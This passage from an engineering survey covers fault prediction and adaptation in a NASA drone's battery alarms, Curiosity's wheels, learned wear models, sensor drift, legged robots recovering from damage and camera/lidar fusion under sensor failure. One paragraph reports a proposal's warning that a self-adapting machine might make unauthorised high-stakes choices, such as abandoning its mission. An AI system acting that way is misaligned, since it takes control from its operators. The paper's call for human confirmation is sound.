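The researchers also tested a fault that drains the batteries. After about 200 seconds, they connected a resistor across the batteries to imitate a short in the wiring. The program detected the fault by comparing the current leaving the batteries with the current reaching the motors, and added the difference to the expected load. With a 1-ohm resistor, the forecast soon showed the batteries running out before the end of the flight, and the voltage reached its lower limit at about 500 seconds. With 5 or 10 ohms, the forecasts became less certain at first, then correctly showed the batteries lasting until the end of the flight.

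### When to tell the pilot to land

Langley Research Center, the NASA centre that operates the aircraft, treats flight below 30% charge as high-risk. A 30% charge is enough for at least two failed landing attempts. The software sounds an alarm when it predicts that the weakest battery will reach 30% in two minutes. It only gives advice, and the pilot decides how to land.

Hogge, Bole and colleagues, in *Verification of Prognostic Algorithms to Predict Remaining Flying Time*, tested the alarm on the ground, where running out of charge could not cause a crash. They strapped the aircraft down in a test chamber and ran the motors through a flight plan until the weakest battery showed 28% charge, just past the 30% limit. They could then compare the time of the alarm with the time when the battery crossed the limit. They had three main requirements:

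- In at least 90% of runs, the alarm must come no later than two minutes before the limit.
- In at least 90% of runs, it must come no earlier than three minutes before.
- In at least 90% of trials, the estimated charge at the end must be within five percentage points of the value worked out from the battery's resting voltage.

The team deliberately biased the software toward early alarms, because a late alarm can lead to the loss of the aircraft, while an early one shortens the flight by a minute. The software calculates drag using airspeeds 9% higher than planned, because gusts and imperfect trim had made previous alarms late. Kulkarni, Hogge and Quach, in *Remaining Flying Time Prediction Implementing Battery Prognostics Framework for Electric UAV's*, applied a similar rule to flight tests. The typical error was within 20% either way, but they allowed predictions to be up to 40% too short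 and not at all too long. With ten minutes actually left, any forecast from six to ten minutes was acceptable.

In 36 ground runs, one alarm came too late and 13 came too early. The software met the first requirement, since 97% of alarms came in time, but clearly failed the second, since only 64% were not too early. It met the third because only four of 144 charge estimates were off by more than five points.

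The first two requirements measure the alarm's timing against the moment the software's own charge estimate reached 30%. If that estimate were wrong, the alarm could be on time by this measure and still leave the pilot short of charge. The resting-voltage check is more independent, but Hogge and colleagues had adjusted each battery's modelled resistance until the estimated charge stayed constant while the battery rested after a run. The four-in-144 figure therefore comes from a model fitted partly to the behaviour it was tested on. Strapping the aircraft down also removed wind and turbulence, which are important sources of uncertainty about the load.

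### The batteries aged between tests

The team made 26 of the 36 runs in 2014 and the other ten a year later. In the first series, once the battery capacities were correct, the alarm came an average of 2.9 minutes before the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.18 minutes. Adding the later runs raised the standard deviation to about 0.4 minutes, and the last eight runs were the worst.

By then the batteries had lost nearly 20% of their original capacity, the point at which their manufacturer considered them worn out. The software did not detect this by itself because C_max is a fixed number in the circuit model, and somebody has to measure it on the ground. The values in use were a year old and too high.

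This is dangerous because the alarm can come too late. Suppose a battery that once held 100 units of charge now holds only 90, but a program that only counts the charge drawn still assumes 100. The flight uses 5 units a minute. After 60 units, the program computes a charge of 40% and sounds the alarm meant to come two minutes before the charge reaches 30%. The battery actually holds 30 of its 90 units, or 33%, and will fall to 27 units, or 30%, in 36 seconds. A filter that also compares voltages will correct some of this error but may not correct all of it. NASA notes in a presentation on the aircraft that the correct time for the warning depends on the battery's age as well as its charge.

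Hogge and colleagues responded by measuring each battery's capacity again after every ten recharges. This helped with the late alarms, but many alarms were still too early. A slow discharge measures capacity well but is poor for measuring internal resistance, which also changes with age and requires a high current to measure clearly. Measurement had also been a problem in the first series, where the team originally estimated capacity from high-current runs. Replacing those estimates moved the average warning from 2.4 to 2.9 minutes, although the batteries and flights were unchanged.

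Later work added a more detailed model based on battery chemistry. In *Performance of Two Battery Prognostic Applications used by Two Octocopters*, Hogge, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) ran it and a circuit model on two eight-rotor drones. Both models still took their parameters from laboratory tests and kept them constant during a flight. This is reasonable for a drone that lands every half hour, because battery capacity hardly changes in one flight. A vehicle that nobody can retrieve would have to update the parameters itself.

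### Curiosity's wheels

NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012 with six aluminium wheels, each 50 cm across. The skin between the raised treads is 0.75 mm thick. Engineers expected some dents and holes, but in late 2013 the damage began to grow much faster than they had planned for. The rover was crossing ground with sharp rocks fixed in place, which punctured the skin, and repeated bending spread the cracks.

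Nobody can replace the wheels, so the team at JPL, which operates the rover, chose smoother routes, sometimes drove backwards and regularly photographed the wheels with the camera on the rover's arm. JPL also ran test wheels on Earth until they failed, to find out which visible damage best indicated the remaining life. Broken treads are a better sign of wear than holes in the skin, because the treads carry much of the load. The tests indicated that a wheel with three of its 19 treads broken had used about 60% of its life.

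This gave the operators a measure of damage they could count in a photograph. In March 2017, after 16 km of driving, they found the first two broken treads, both on the left middle wheel. If a wheel has used at most 60% of its life after 16 km, it should last at least 16 / 0.6 = 27 km in total, assuming the terrain and driving style stay the same. That assumption matters because the damage had been slow in the first year and fast in the second.

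In the same year, JPL gave the rover new traction-control software to reduce the load on the wheels. Originally, all six wheels turned at the same speed when the rover drove straight. But a wheel climbing a rock has further to travel than one on flat ground. If the rover moves forward at 4 cm/s and one wheel is climbing a 30° slope, that wheel must roll at 4 / cos 30°, or about 4.6 cm/s, to keep up. If it rolls more slowly, the other wheels drag or push it against the rock. The software estimates the slope under each wheel from the suspension angles and adjusts the wheel speeds. It also detects when a wheel has lifted off the ground, which puts extra load on the others, and slows or speeds up the other wheels until the lifted wheel comes down. In tests on Earth, the software reduced the load on the front wheels by 20% and on the middle wheels by 11%.

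The rover makes these speed adjustments on its own because a radio signal takes several minutes to reach Mars. The adjustments respond to the terrain, not to the condition of the wheels. People on Earth inspect photographs of the wheels, estimate their remaining life, and use that estimate to choose the route and decide how often to check again. In 2022, after finding a fifth broken tread on the left middle wheel, they went back to photographing the wheels every 500 m instead of every 1,000 m.

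In September 2024, when the rover had driven about 32 km, a NASA mission update showed large holes in the right middle wheel but described the wheel as holding up well. The wheels had outlasted the simple 27 km projection. This doesn't prove that traction control was responsible, since the routes also changed and the projection was a minimum. JPL also has a fallback, because its ground tests showed that the rover could drive on a wheel's outer rim if the damaged inner section came off.

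### Learning to predict wear from data

The Edge 540 and Curiosity forecasts both depend on tests that engineers designed for a particular part. A learned model could avoid some of this work by using old records to find how sensor readings relate to remaining life, but records that include the true remaining life are hard to get.

*Machine Learning-Based Battery State-of-health Prediction for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes a predictor that estimates the remaining capacity of drone batteries. A battery reaches the end of its life when a cell fails or its capacity drops to 80% of the original value. Measuring capacity required fully discharging the battery, which damages it, so the experimenters measured it only after every ten runs and estimated the values in between by linear interpolation.

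Suppose the capacity is 96% after run 20 and 94% after run 30. A straight line between them gives 95% after run 25. If one hard flight at run 29 did nearly all the damage, the true value after run 25 was close to 96%, so the training data are off by about one percentage point. That error is small compared with the full range of capacity, but it is about half of the wear between runs 20 and 30. A model trained on such data learns to predict smooth wear even when the real wear is uneven. Testing it against other values from the same straight lines would not reveal the mistake.

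Researchers often test life predictors on simulated turbofan engines, partly because the simulation already provides the true remaining life. NASA released the best-known data of this kind in 2008. Each training record follows one engine flight by flight until it fails, with readings from 21 sensors. The test records stop earlier, and the predictor must estimate how many flights were left. The original scoring rule penalises late predictions more than early ones, much like the Edge 540 alarm. An estimate 20 flights too long adds 6.4 penalty points, and one 20 flights too short adds 3.7.

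A good score on this test shows that a network can extract a wear pattern from noisy readings. It is much weaker evidence that the network would work on a real engine, because all the engines in the test come from one simulator, and the training and test engines wear out according to the same equations. Operators usually repair real engines before they fail, which leaves few complete records to learn from.

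The same limit applies to the uncertainty ranges. If a predictor gives a 90% range for each of 100 test engines and the true life falls inside 90 of them, its confidence calibration is good for those engines. On a different machine, or the same machine on harder routes, a distribution shift can make the ranges far too narrow. The predictor has no built-in way to detect this, because it processes a record from an unfamiliar machine like any other. A physical model can also be wrong, as the Edge 540's model was about capacity, but its engineers could trace the error to one parameter and measure it again.

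### When the sensor wears out too

Thai, Do and colleagues (2025) report in *Impacts of Sensor Degradation on Measurement Uncertainty in Prognostics and Maintenance Decision-making* that many maintenance models assume sensor performance stays constant, which is often false. Thermocouples age, the wires in resistance thermometers oxidise, and dirt builds up on the covers of solar sensors. They searched four databases, found 824 records and selected 85 relevant papers. Publications on the subject began to increase noticeably only around 2018.

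Sensor drift is particularly troublesome here because it looks like wear. Both are slow and tend to continue in one direction, so an innovation test has no sudden jump to catch. If a current sensor drifts until it reads 2% low, a capacity test on a healthy battery will give a result 2% too low, and the battery will seem to have aged. If the sensor drifts until it reads 2% high, the test will miss a real 2% loss of capacity. Improving weather hid the wear on the scratched lens in a similar way.

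The Edge 540's fault detector has the same weakness. Two packs in series supply about 38 V, so a 10-ohm resistor draws 3.8 A. A battery current sensor that reads 3.8 A too high would produce the same difference between battery and motor current. The program would then add a load that doesn't exist, and its warning to land would come too early. If the motor current sensor read too high instead, it could conceal a real drain. Bole and colleagues acknowledge that their detector considers only extra loads, and that handling faulty sensors would require more analytical redundancy. The voltage could help distinguish a real drain from a sensor error, because only a real one empties the battery faster.

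Thai and colleagues also report that drift makes calibration less accurate, so sensors need recalibrating more often. Recalibrating an aircraft's sensors costs money and keeps the aircraft on the ground. Recalibration may be impossible on a lander or an underwater vehicle, which then has to rely on comparisons between sensors that are all ageing together.

### A proposal for machines that allow for their own ageing

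The Edge 540's software passes its forecast to a pilot, and Curiosity's operators estimate wheel life themselves. A July 2026 proposal, *Machines that know they are aging* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar), would let the machine use such estimates to change its own plans. The paper describes an underwater vehicle that has inspected pipelines for two years. Its battery has shrunk and its depth sensors have drifted, but its software still plans missions as if the vehicle were new. The paper calls the eventual result "agnostic collapse", in which no single part breaks but the vehicle's abilities fall below what its plans assume.

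Their framework, Aging-Aware Autonomous Intelligence, has three parts:

1. **Estimating health.** The machine gives its power supply, sensors, memory and processors each a score from 1 (fully healthy) to 0 (failed). Models of physical wear update the scores, and the machine considers them together, because heat, for instance, ages batteries and processors at the same time.
2. **Adjusting the computation.** As the scores fall, the machine switches to smaller neural networks, plans less far ahead and favours tasks that achieve the most for their cost.
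3. **Rationing the remaining life.** The machine first operates normally, then saves resources, and finally shuts down everything except a minimal core in an order fixed in advance.

In a 2002 simulation, Reichard's underwater vehicles already redistributed a search when one of them lost power capacity, and Remote Agent could replan around a failed device. The proposal extends this kind of adaptation to gradual wear in every major subsystem, including the computer that runs the software.

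The evidence for using a single score is still thin. Chin and colleagues mention simulations of a marine vehicle in which software that ignored ageing did well early in a long mission and then steadily worse. They give no figures, comparison with simpler rules or hardware tests. A single score also leaves out information that the Edge 540 tests showed to be important. A battery with 20% less capacity and a battery with higher internal resistance might both score 0.8, but the first should make shorter flights and the second should avoid steep climbs. The score also doesn't show whether the true value could be 0.6, which matters when the sensors used to estimate it are ageing as well.

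Chin and colleagues also warn that a machine that can change its decisions based on its estimate of its own condition may make important operational choices that its designers neither expected nor authorised. For example, a drifting sensor could lead a healthy vehicle to abandon its mission and shut down most of its systems. Chin and colleagues want explicit, auditable criteria for each change of mode, safe defaults, and human confirmation of high-stakes decisions. Confirmation is practical for a rover whose operators plan its drives in advance, but an underwater vehicle that is out of contact for days would have to rely on the criteria and defaults.

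## Walking robots that adapt to damage

A walking robot that loses power in one knee may fall within a second, which leaves engineers no time to measure the damage as they did for the battery and wheel forecasts in the previous cases. Roboticists have therefore looked for controllers that keep a damaged robot moving without first identifying what has broken.

### Trial and error with a map of gaits

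In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in Nature in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues argued against relying on self-diagnosis. Self-monitoring sensors are expensive, and engineers can't foresee every kind of damage. Recovery also fails if the diagnosis is wrong or if nobody has prepared a plan for that fault. Injured animals manage without a diagnosis by trying different ways of limping until they find one that hurts less.

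The experimenters used a six-legged robot with 18 motors and a depth camera to estimate its walking speed. Each gait had 36 parameters, far too many to search after damage, so they did most of the search beforehand on a simulated, undamaged robot. They sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, using five values per leg, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types. A computer simulated 40 million gaits in about two weeks and kept the fastest of each type. The resulting map held about 13,000 gaits.

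When its performance drops, the robot repeats these steps:

1. **Choose.** It picks a gait with a high predicted speed, with some preference for types whose speed is still uncertain.
2. **Test.** It walks with that gait and measures the actual speed.
3. **Update.** It corrects the predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
4. **Stop or repeat.** It stops when a tested gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed predicted for any gait in the map.

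Leaving out measurement noise, the correction after one test is

new prediction = old prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed)

where k is the similarity between the tested gait and the other gait, from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the map predicts 0.30 m/s for a gait and the damaged robot manages only 0.05 m/s. The prediction for a similar gait (k = 0.8) falls from 0.28 to 0.08 m/s. A very different gait (k = 0.1) falls only from 0.25 to 0.225 m/s, so it is a better choice for the next trial. One bad result can rule out a whole group of gaits that rely on the broken leg, although the robot never identifies the leg.

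Cully and colleagues ran 40 trials of the whole procedure for each type of damage. The table gives median speeds on the real robot:

| Damage | Standard gait | Gait found by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

Across these four damage cases, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight tests. The same method worked for 14 kinds of joint damage on a robot arm, usually in under 30 seconds. Without the map, a standard search through the 36 gait parameters found no working gait.

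This is strong evidence that a robot can recover without a diagnosis, because the damage was physical and the map contained no damaged robots. But the robot has to interrupt its work to experiment, and a bad trial would be worse for a two-legged robot than for a six-legged one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) summarises a later method, "reset-free trial and error", which also builds a model of the damaged robot and uses it to plan the next actions.

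The search also worked on slopes, for both damaged and undamaged robots. It finds a gait that suits the current conditions, whether the old one failed because of the slope or a missing leg.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) cut the adaptation time to less than a second by moving all the trial and error into simulation. Their four-legged robot, the A1, has 12 motors and weighs about 12 kg.

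The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and gradually becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. Here the reward was for walking forward without jerky or wasteful movements. The network, called a policy, converts sensor readings into joint commands.

If the simulator always used the same floor and the same motors, the policy would be likely to fail on a real robot that differed from the simulated one. Kumar and colleagues therefore varied the friction, the payload (from 0 to 6 kg) and the motor strength (from 90% to 110% of normal), among other conditions. Roboticists call this domain randomisation. Used alone, it tends to produce a cautious gait, because one way of walking has to work in every condition. RMA adds information about the current conditions in four steps:

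1. **Compress the conditions.** The simulator supplies 17 numbers: the strengths of the 12 motors, three for the payload and its position, one for friction and one for terrain height. An encoder network compresses them into a code of eight numbers.
2. **Train the policy.** The policy receives the code, the previous command and the robot's state, which includes joint angles, joint speeds, tilt and foot contacts. It outputs 12 target joint angles. Training the policy and encoder together took about a day and 1.2 billion simulated steps.
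3. **Train the adaptation module.** A real robot has no access to the 17 numbers, so another network learns to estimate the code from the last half second of states and commands. This is possible because the difference between the commanded and actual movement depends on the conditions. The simulated robot walks using the module's own poor early estimates, so the training data include stumbles.
4. **Run both on the robot.** The policy issues commands 100 times a second, and the adaptation module updates the code ten times a second.

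In simulated tests with conditions slightly outside the training ranges, Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with these alternatives:

| Version | Success rate | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with the true code | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Domain randomisation without a code | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Network that estimates the 17 conditions instead of the code | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
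| RMA without the adaptation module | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Code adjusted through trials in the new conditions | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

Removing the adaptation module lowered performance by 21 percentage points, while replacing its estimates with the true code raised it by less than three. Estimating the physical conditions was also much less successful than estimating the code. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such explicit estimates are difficult and unnecessary. Several combinations of conditions can produce the same movement, so a network often lacks the information to identify the right one. The code only has to lead to a suitable action and, as they note, need not be correct in a "ground truth" sense.

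The real robot carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate, and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one of these runs, the code changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed on the slippery surface. Kumar and colleagues list wear and tear among the problems robots must adapt to, but they varied motor strength by only 10% either way in training, and their indoor and outdoor trials tested loads and terrain, not weakened motors.

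### A weak motor or a soft floor

Suppose a four-legged robot patrols a factory, and its body dips towards the left hind leg whenever that leg carries weight. The knee motor may have weakened, or the foot may be sinking into a rubber mat. In either case, the robot can keep walking by shifting weight to the other legs and stepping more carefully. But the other decisions are different:

| Decision | Weak knee motor | Soft floor |
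|---|---|---|
| Route | Avoid stairs and return early | Continue the patrol |
| Payload | Reduce it | Leave it unchanged |
| Shared map | No change | Mark the soft area for other robots |
| Maintenance | Inspect the motor | None |

The joint readings may help distinguish a weak knee from a soft mat, because a weak knee bends further than commanded, while on a mat the foot sinks. But if the same correction works in both cases, RMA's training doesn't require the encoder to give them different codes. Some overlap is unavoidable because the encoder computes a continuous function, and no continuous function can give every combination of 17 independent quantities its own code of eight numbers.

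Engineers could train another network to estimate motor strength from the code, and it might partly succeed. RMA itself produces no separate estimate of the robot's health for a planner, operator or maintenance system to use. To tell whether the robot or the ground is causing a problem, a program could check whether the problem continues on concrete, but it would need a record much longer than half a second.

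In *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025), a ground vehicle's software deliberately combines the effects of the vehicle and its environment into a single "situation" and detects when the situation changes. This made adaptation safer in simulation and in real trials. But a new situation could be a soft tyre or a muddy road, and anyone sent to recover the vehicle would want to know which.

Good adaptation can hide wear. *SATA* (2025) simulated a sudden drop in one leg's maximum torque to 20% of normal, and the robot stayed stable because its other legs pushed harder. If a motor on a robot like this weakened gradually, a monitor that checked only walking speed might not detect the problem until the other legs could no longer compensate.

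### Faults included in training

Later researchers trained policies on much larger faults than RMA's 10%. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. Heavy robots are harder to save from a fall with quick corrective steps, so the policy controls stepping frequency as well as joint angles.

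In each training run, one random joint lost most of its torque at a random moment. Early in training, the joint kept 25% of its torque, and the experimenters reduced this towards zero as the policy improved. A second network, which scored the policy's behaviour during training, received a list of the failed joints. The policy didn't receive this list, but learned to reproduce the scoring network's internal encoding from three successive sets of body-sensor readings.

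Gravina and colleagues then tested each trained policy on 1,024 simulated robots on stepped terrain, with one joint losing power after five seconds. The full method performed best among the versions without access to the true fault, and knee failures were generally the hardest to handle. Adding a single past reading, taken 20 milliseconds earlier, provided most of the benefit of using past readings. On the real Kyon, the policy kept the robot walking on a flat floor after its left rear knee lost power, but the paper does not report the number of trials. The simulated robots received exact terrain heights, which the real robot did not measure.

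### Damage absent from training

A policy that copes with a fault it has practised may still fail with a new one. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, tested this on real robots. Their company, Skild AI, trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with different legs, wheels and weights. The policy can use up to about 18 seconds of past movement, compared with half a second for RMA. None of the following conditions was part of the training:

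- **A locked knee.** The experimenters used software to lock one knee of a Go2, a small four-legged robot. It tipped forwards, then walked on three legs after two to three seconds.
- **Missing lower legs.** They cut off a robot's lower legs. At first it only stepped in place. According to the main text it began to walk after seven to eight seconds, although a caption in the same paper gives "tens of seconds".
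- **Stilts.** They made a robot's legs much longer than any in training. It took a few unstable steps, then walked steadily.

The policy can also keep its memory after a fall. When Liu and colleagues ran it on a two-legged robot without ankle motors, the robot fell on the first attempt and walked stably on the third.

The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations, so they show that such recoveries are possible but not how reliable they are. In more systematic simulation tests, across ten undamaged robots that were not in the training set, the policy scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal. A version with exact information about the robot's body but a much shorter memory scored 0.78, so the longer record of movement helped more than the body information for these robots.

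Kyon's policy needed only a few readings to respond to a fault it had trained on, while LocoFormer took seconds to adapt to new damage. The robots and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but it makes sense that recognising a familiar pattern is quicker than finding a new gait.

Continued adaptation can also reduce a robot's performance. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid whose software corrects the commands of a fixed policy as the robot walks. The corrections helped with mild and moderate faults in the motors and joints, but made performance worse at some of the most severe levels. An estimate of the fault's severity could help determine when the robot should stop adapting and sit down.

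### A health estimate for every joint

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, made the health state explicit. Each joint j has a health value h between 0 (disabled) and 1 (fully working), which scales the policy's command a:

executed command = hⱼ × aⱼ

A network called HealthNet estimates all the health values from the last ten observations and commands and passes the estimates to the policy. During training the simulator supplies the true values, so HealthNet can learn from its errors. The table shows some of the results with degraded joints, all in simulation. The arm's figures are success rates, and the others are reward scores that are comparable only within a row.

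| Task | Trained without faults | Trained with faults | Trained with faults and health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 on flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie (two legs) on flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Simple two-legged walker | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Arm stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

In the walking tasks shown, training with faults helped only a little, but adding the health estimates helped much more. A version with one overall health value reached 82.3% of the full method's performance. This supports the earlier objection to giving a subsystem a single health score, because a robot with one very weak knee needs a different gait from one whose joints are all slightly weak.

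The experiment does not show whether explicit estimates are better than an implicit code. Removing HealthNet also removed the ten-step history, so some of the improvement may come from the history rather than the health values. A fairer test would give another policy the same history and let it learn its own code, as in RMA.

The simulated faults are also simpler than real ones. For Go2 and Cassie, the health value scales how far the target angle moves from a default pose. A joint with zero health holds that pose, whereas a real motor without power would go limp. Gravina and colleagues scaled the torque instead, which is closer to a power failure. Zhang and colleagues kept the faults fixed during most runs and plan to test on hardware and with time-varying faults. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), which covers robot arms, models how temperature,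 current and voltage affect the motors, but its curves do not come from any particular motor.

Even if its output is labeled "joint health", a network trained in a simulator with weak motors but no soft floors may well attribute a sinking foot to a weak motor. Training would have to include both weak motors and soft floors, along with measurements that differ between them, such as motor current or temperature.

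### Missing and biased body sensors

A walking robot usually has an IMU as well as encoders that measure its joint angles. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a real humanoid that walks and recovers from pushes using only joint encoders, though less robustly than with an IMU. In simulation, a policy without an IMU could still estimate the missing measurements reasonably well if it also received its previous joint commands. Without those commands, its estimates were poor and the robot failed to recover from a push. The difference between the commanded and actual joint angles contains information about the forces on the body, so using it to estimate the IMU's measurements is a learned form of analytical redundancy.

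However, this policy trained without an IMU from the start. A policy that normally uses an IMU may respond very differently if the sensor fails mid-step, especially if it keeps sending plausible but false values.

*Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) reports a test in which every joint reading had a constant bias instead of the random noise used in training. Performance fell much faster when the policy used terrain measurements centred on the body than when it used distance sensors on the feet. To use the body-centred measurements, the software must calculate each foot's position from the joint angles. With a 20 cm lower leg, a 3° error at the knee moves the calculated foot position by about 1 cm, which may be enough to miss the edge of a step. The policy using foot sensors was also less affected when the lower legs were up to 20% longer or shorter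 than the software assumed. Sensor placement can therefore reduce the effect of a fault without the robot having to diagnose it.

### Using a diagnosis without waiting for one

The main advantages of implicit adaptation are that it can begin with the next few readings and that engineers don't have to list every fault or prepare a response to each one. But other programs can use an explicit diagnosis, like Livingstone's on Deep Space 1, and engineers can check it afterwards.

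Both approaches have been used on quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses an implicit code to adapt to weakened motors. In simulation, its method succeeded in 95% of tests, compared with 86% for existing adaptation methods, and reduced the typical position error from 15.3 to 12.9 cm. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) uses an explicit diagnosis and a controller based on a physical model. Unlike the first method, it also sends the diagnosis to a planner, which can then choose paths that suit a drone spinning rapidly after a rotor failure. This system flew a real drone through cluttered rooms and a forest. The tests are too different to rank the two methods.

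Some walking robots combine learned fault diagnosis with learned control. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, trained a network to classify faults from recent body-sensor readings and activate the matching specialist policy. The four classes were no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg and two failed hind legs. Specialists are useful because the gaits have little in common, since a robot with three working legs can still step, while one with two failed hind legs has to drag its body.

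In simulation, the specialists scored higher than a single policy in all three fault conditions, with the largest gain when both hind legs failed. Specialists with three layers of 32 units did about as well as a single policy with three layers of 128. In one hardware demonstration, a Go2 crossed rocky ground normally, returned across flat ground using only its front legs, and crossed the rocks again on three legs.

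*Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni, 2026) uses a similar division. A learned detector identifies a damaged leg so that the controller can select a three-legged gait. *FT-WBC* (2026) extends fault-aware control to legged robots with an arm. A weak leg on these robots also affects what the arm can reach, because the body has to lean and support the arm's weight.

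Specialist controllers again require a list of faults. If the robot misclassifies a fault, it uses the wrong gait, and partial wear fits these classes as poorly as it fitted Livingstone's modes. Each added specialist also requires more computation for training. Turrisi and colleagues ran more than 16,000 simulated robots at once, or about 4,000 for each of four conditions. With the five health levels that Zhang and colleagues used, 12 joints have about 244 million combinations, too many to train a specialist for each.

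A more practical combination might use one adaptive policy to keep the robot upright and walking while a separate program diagnoses the damage. That program could compare several minutes of walking on different floors before reporting a weak knee.

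## Camera and lidar networks when a sensor fails

A walking robot's software gets quick feedback about a fault because a weak leg changes the robot's next step. A driverless car's perception network, which converts sensor data into a list of nearby objects, gets much less feedback. If it misses a pedestrian, it normally receives no signal that the list is incomplete.

Most of these networks combine colour and texture from cameras with distances from lidar. Extra sensors improve detection while everything works, but each one is another part that can fail. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the chance that at least one of n sensors has failed as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each sensor. With six cameras, one lidar and an illustrative p of 1%, the result is 6.8%. The formula leaves out common-mode failures, such as road spray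 that dirties several lenses at once.

### From images and laser points to objects

Many current designs put both kinds of data on one overhead grid, called a bird's-eye view, in four steps:

1. One part of the network reduces each camera image to features, which are learned numbers that describe edges, textures and shapes. Another part sorts the lidar points into small boxes and computes features for each box.
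2. The camera branch estimates how far away each part of the image is and uses that distance to place the image features on a grid around the car. The lidar branch flattens its features onto the same grid.
3. The network joins the camera and lidar numbers in each cell and mixes them with those of neighbouring cells.
4. A detection head uses the mixed features to calculate possible objects, each with a type, position, size and confidence. It reports those whose confidence is above a threshold.

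*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose grid has 180 × 180 cells, with 80 camera numbers and 256 lidar numbers for each cell. Other designs start from a fixed set of candidate objects, called queries. For each query, the network gathers the relevant camera and lidar features and determines whether there is an object.

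### A dead camera, step by step

When a camera stops sending pictures, the network still needs an input of the usual size. Researchers usually simulate the failure by replacing the missing image with zeros, which produces a black picture, as in *PoIFusion* (2024).

The black picture still produces features. Each unit in the first layer multiplies nearby pixel values by learned weights, adds the results and then adds a constant b:

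output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

If every pixel value is zero, the first layer outputs only its bias, b, at every position. Later layers turn this into other nearly uniform values. The network then estimates distances for the black image as it would for any other and places the features on the grid. Cells in that camera's view still receive 80 camera numbers, and no value is reserved to mark missing data.

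Suppose a pedestrian stands 40 m behind the car, where the lidar returns only a few points. In this example, with invented figures, the network reports objects with a confidence above 0.3:

| Behind the car | Highest confidence | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, camera working | 0.70 | One pedestrian |
| Pedestrian, camera dead | 0.15 | Nothing |
| Nobody, camera working | 0.02 | Nothing |

The planner, the program that chooses the car's path, receives the same empty list in the last two cases and may treat the space as free. A simple timer can detect that no picture has arrived, but that information is lost when the software replaces the missing picture with zeros.

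A frozen camera causes a different error, because its last picture looks normal. If the car moves at 10 m/s and the picture is half a second old, the network uses a view from 5 m behind the car's current position. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu et al., 2022) reports that one sensor's data can, in rare cases, freeze for over a minute.

Losing the lidar is usually worse than losing the cameras. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) explain that zero-filled lidar features change the combined data so much that the error spreads into later layers and suppresses useful camera features. Several well-known networks then detect almost nothing, even though all their cameras work.

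### Benchmarks from 2022 to 2024

Most of the tests use nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings made with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. Researchers damage the recordings and compare the network's detections with the original labels. They usually measure performance by mean average precision (mAP), which depends on how many real objects the network finds and how many of its detections are correct. On nuScenes, mAP is averaged over ten object types and four distance tolerances, with a maximum of 100.

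Yu and colleagues simulated seven kinds of fault on the nuScenes and Waymo datasets. With no lidar data, all three fusion networks they tested scored zero on both. When they limited the lidar to 120°, a third of the full circle, the nuScenes score of the best network, TransFusion, fell from 66.9 to 20.3, which is 30% of its score with full lidar. TransFusion apparently detected very little in the other two thirds, although the cameras still covered that area.

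In another test, scores fell roughly in proportion to the share of frames that were frozen. TransFusion scored 33.4 with half the lidar frames frozen and 65.9 with half the camera frames frozen.

The benchmark *RoboBEV* (2023) tests two ways of losing camera images. "Camera Crash" removes the same two, four or five cameras continuously. "Frame Lost" drops frames at random, so a network that remembers earlier frames may be able to fill the gaps. The extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), covers 33 models and adds tests of lidar failure.

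Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, tested five fusion networks with ten kinds of damage at three levels. They used the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. These are the results for sensor and alignment faults, averaged over the three levels:

| Fault | Levels | Share of healthy score kept, worst to best network |
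|---|---|---|
| Missing camera pictures | 20%, 40%, 60% | 84.2% to 98.5% |
| Fewer lidar beams | 16, 8, 4 | 63.3% to 78.6% |
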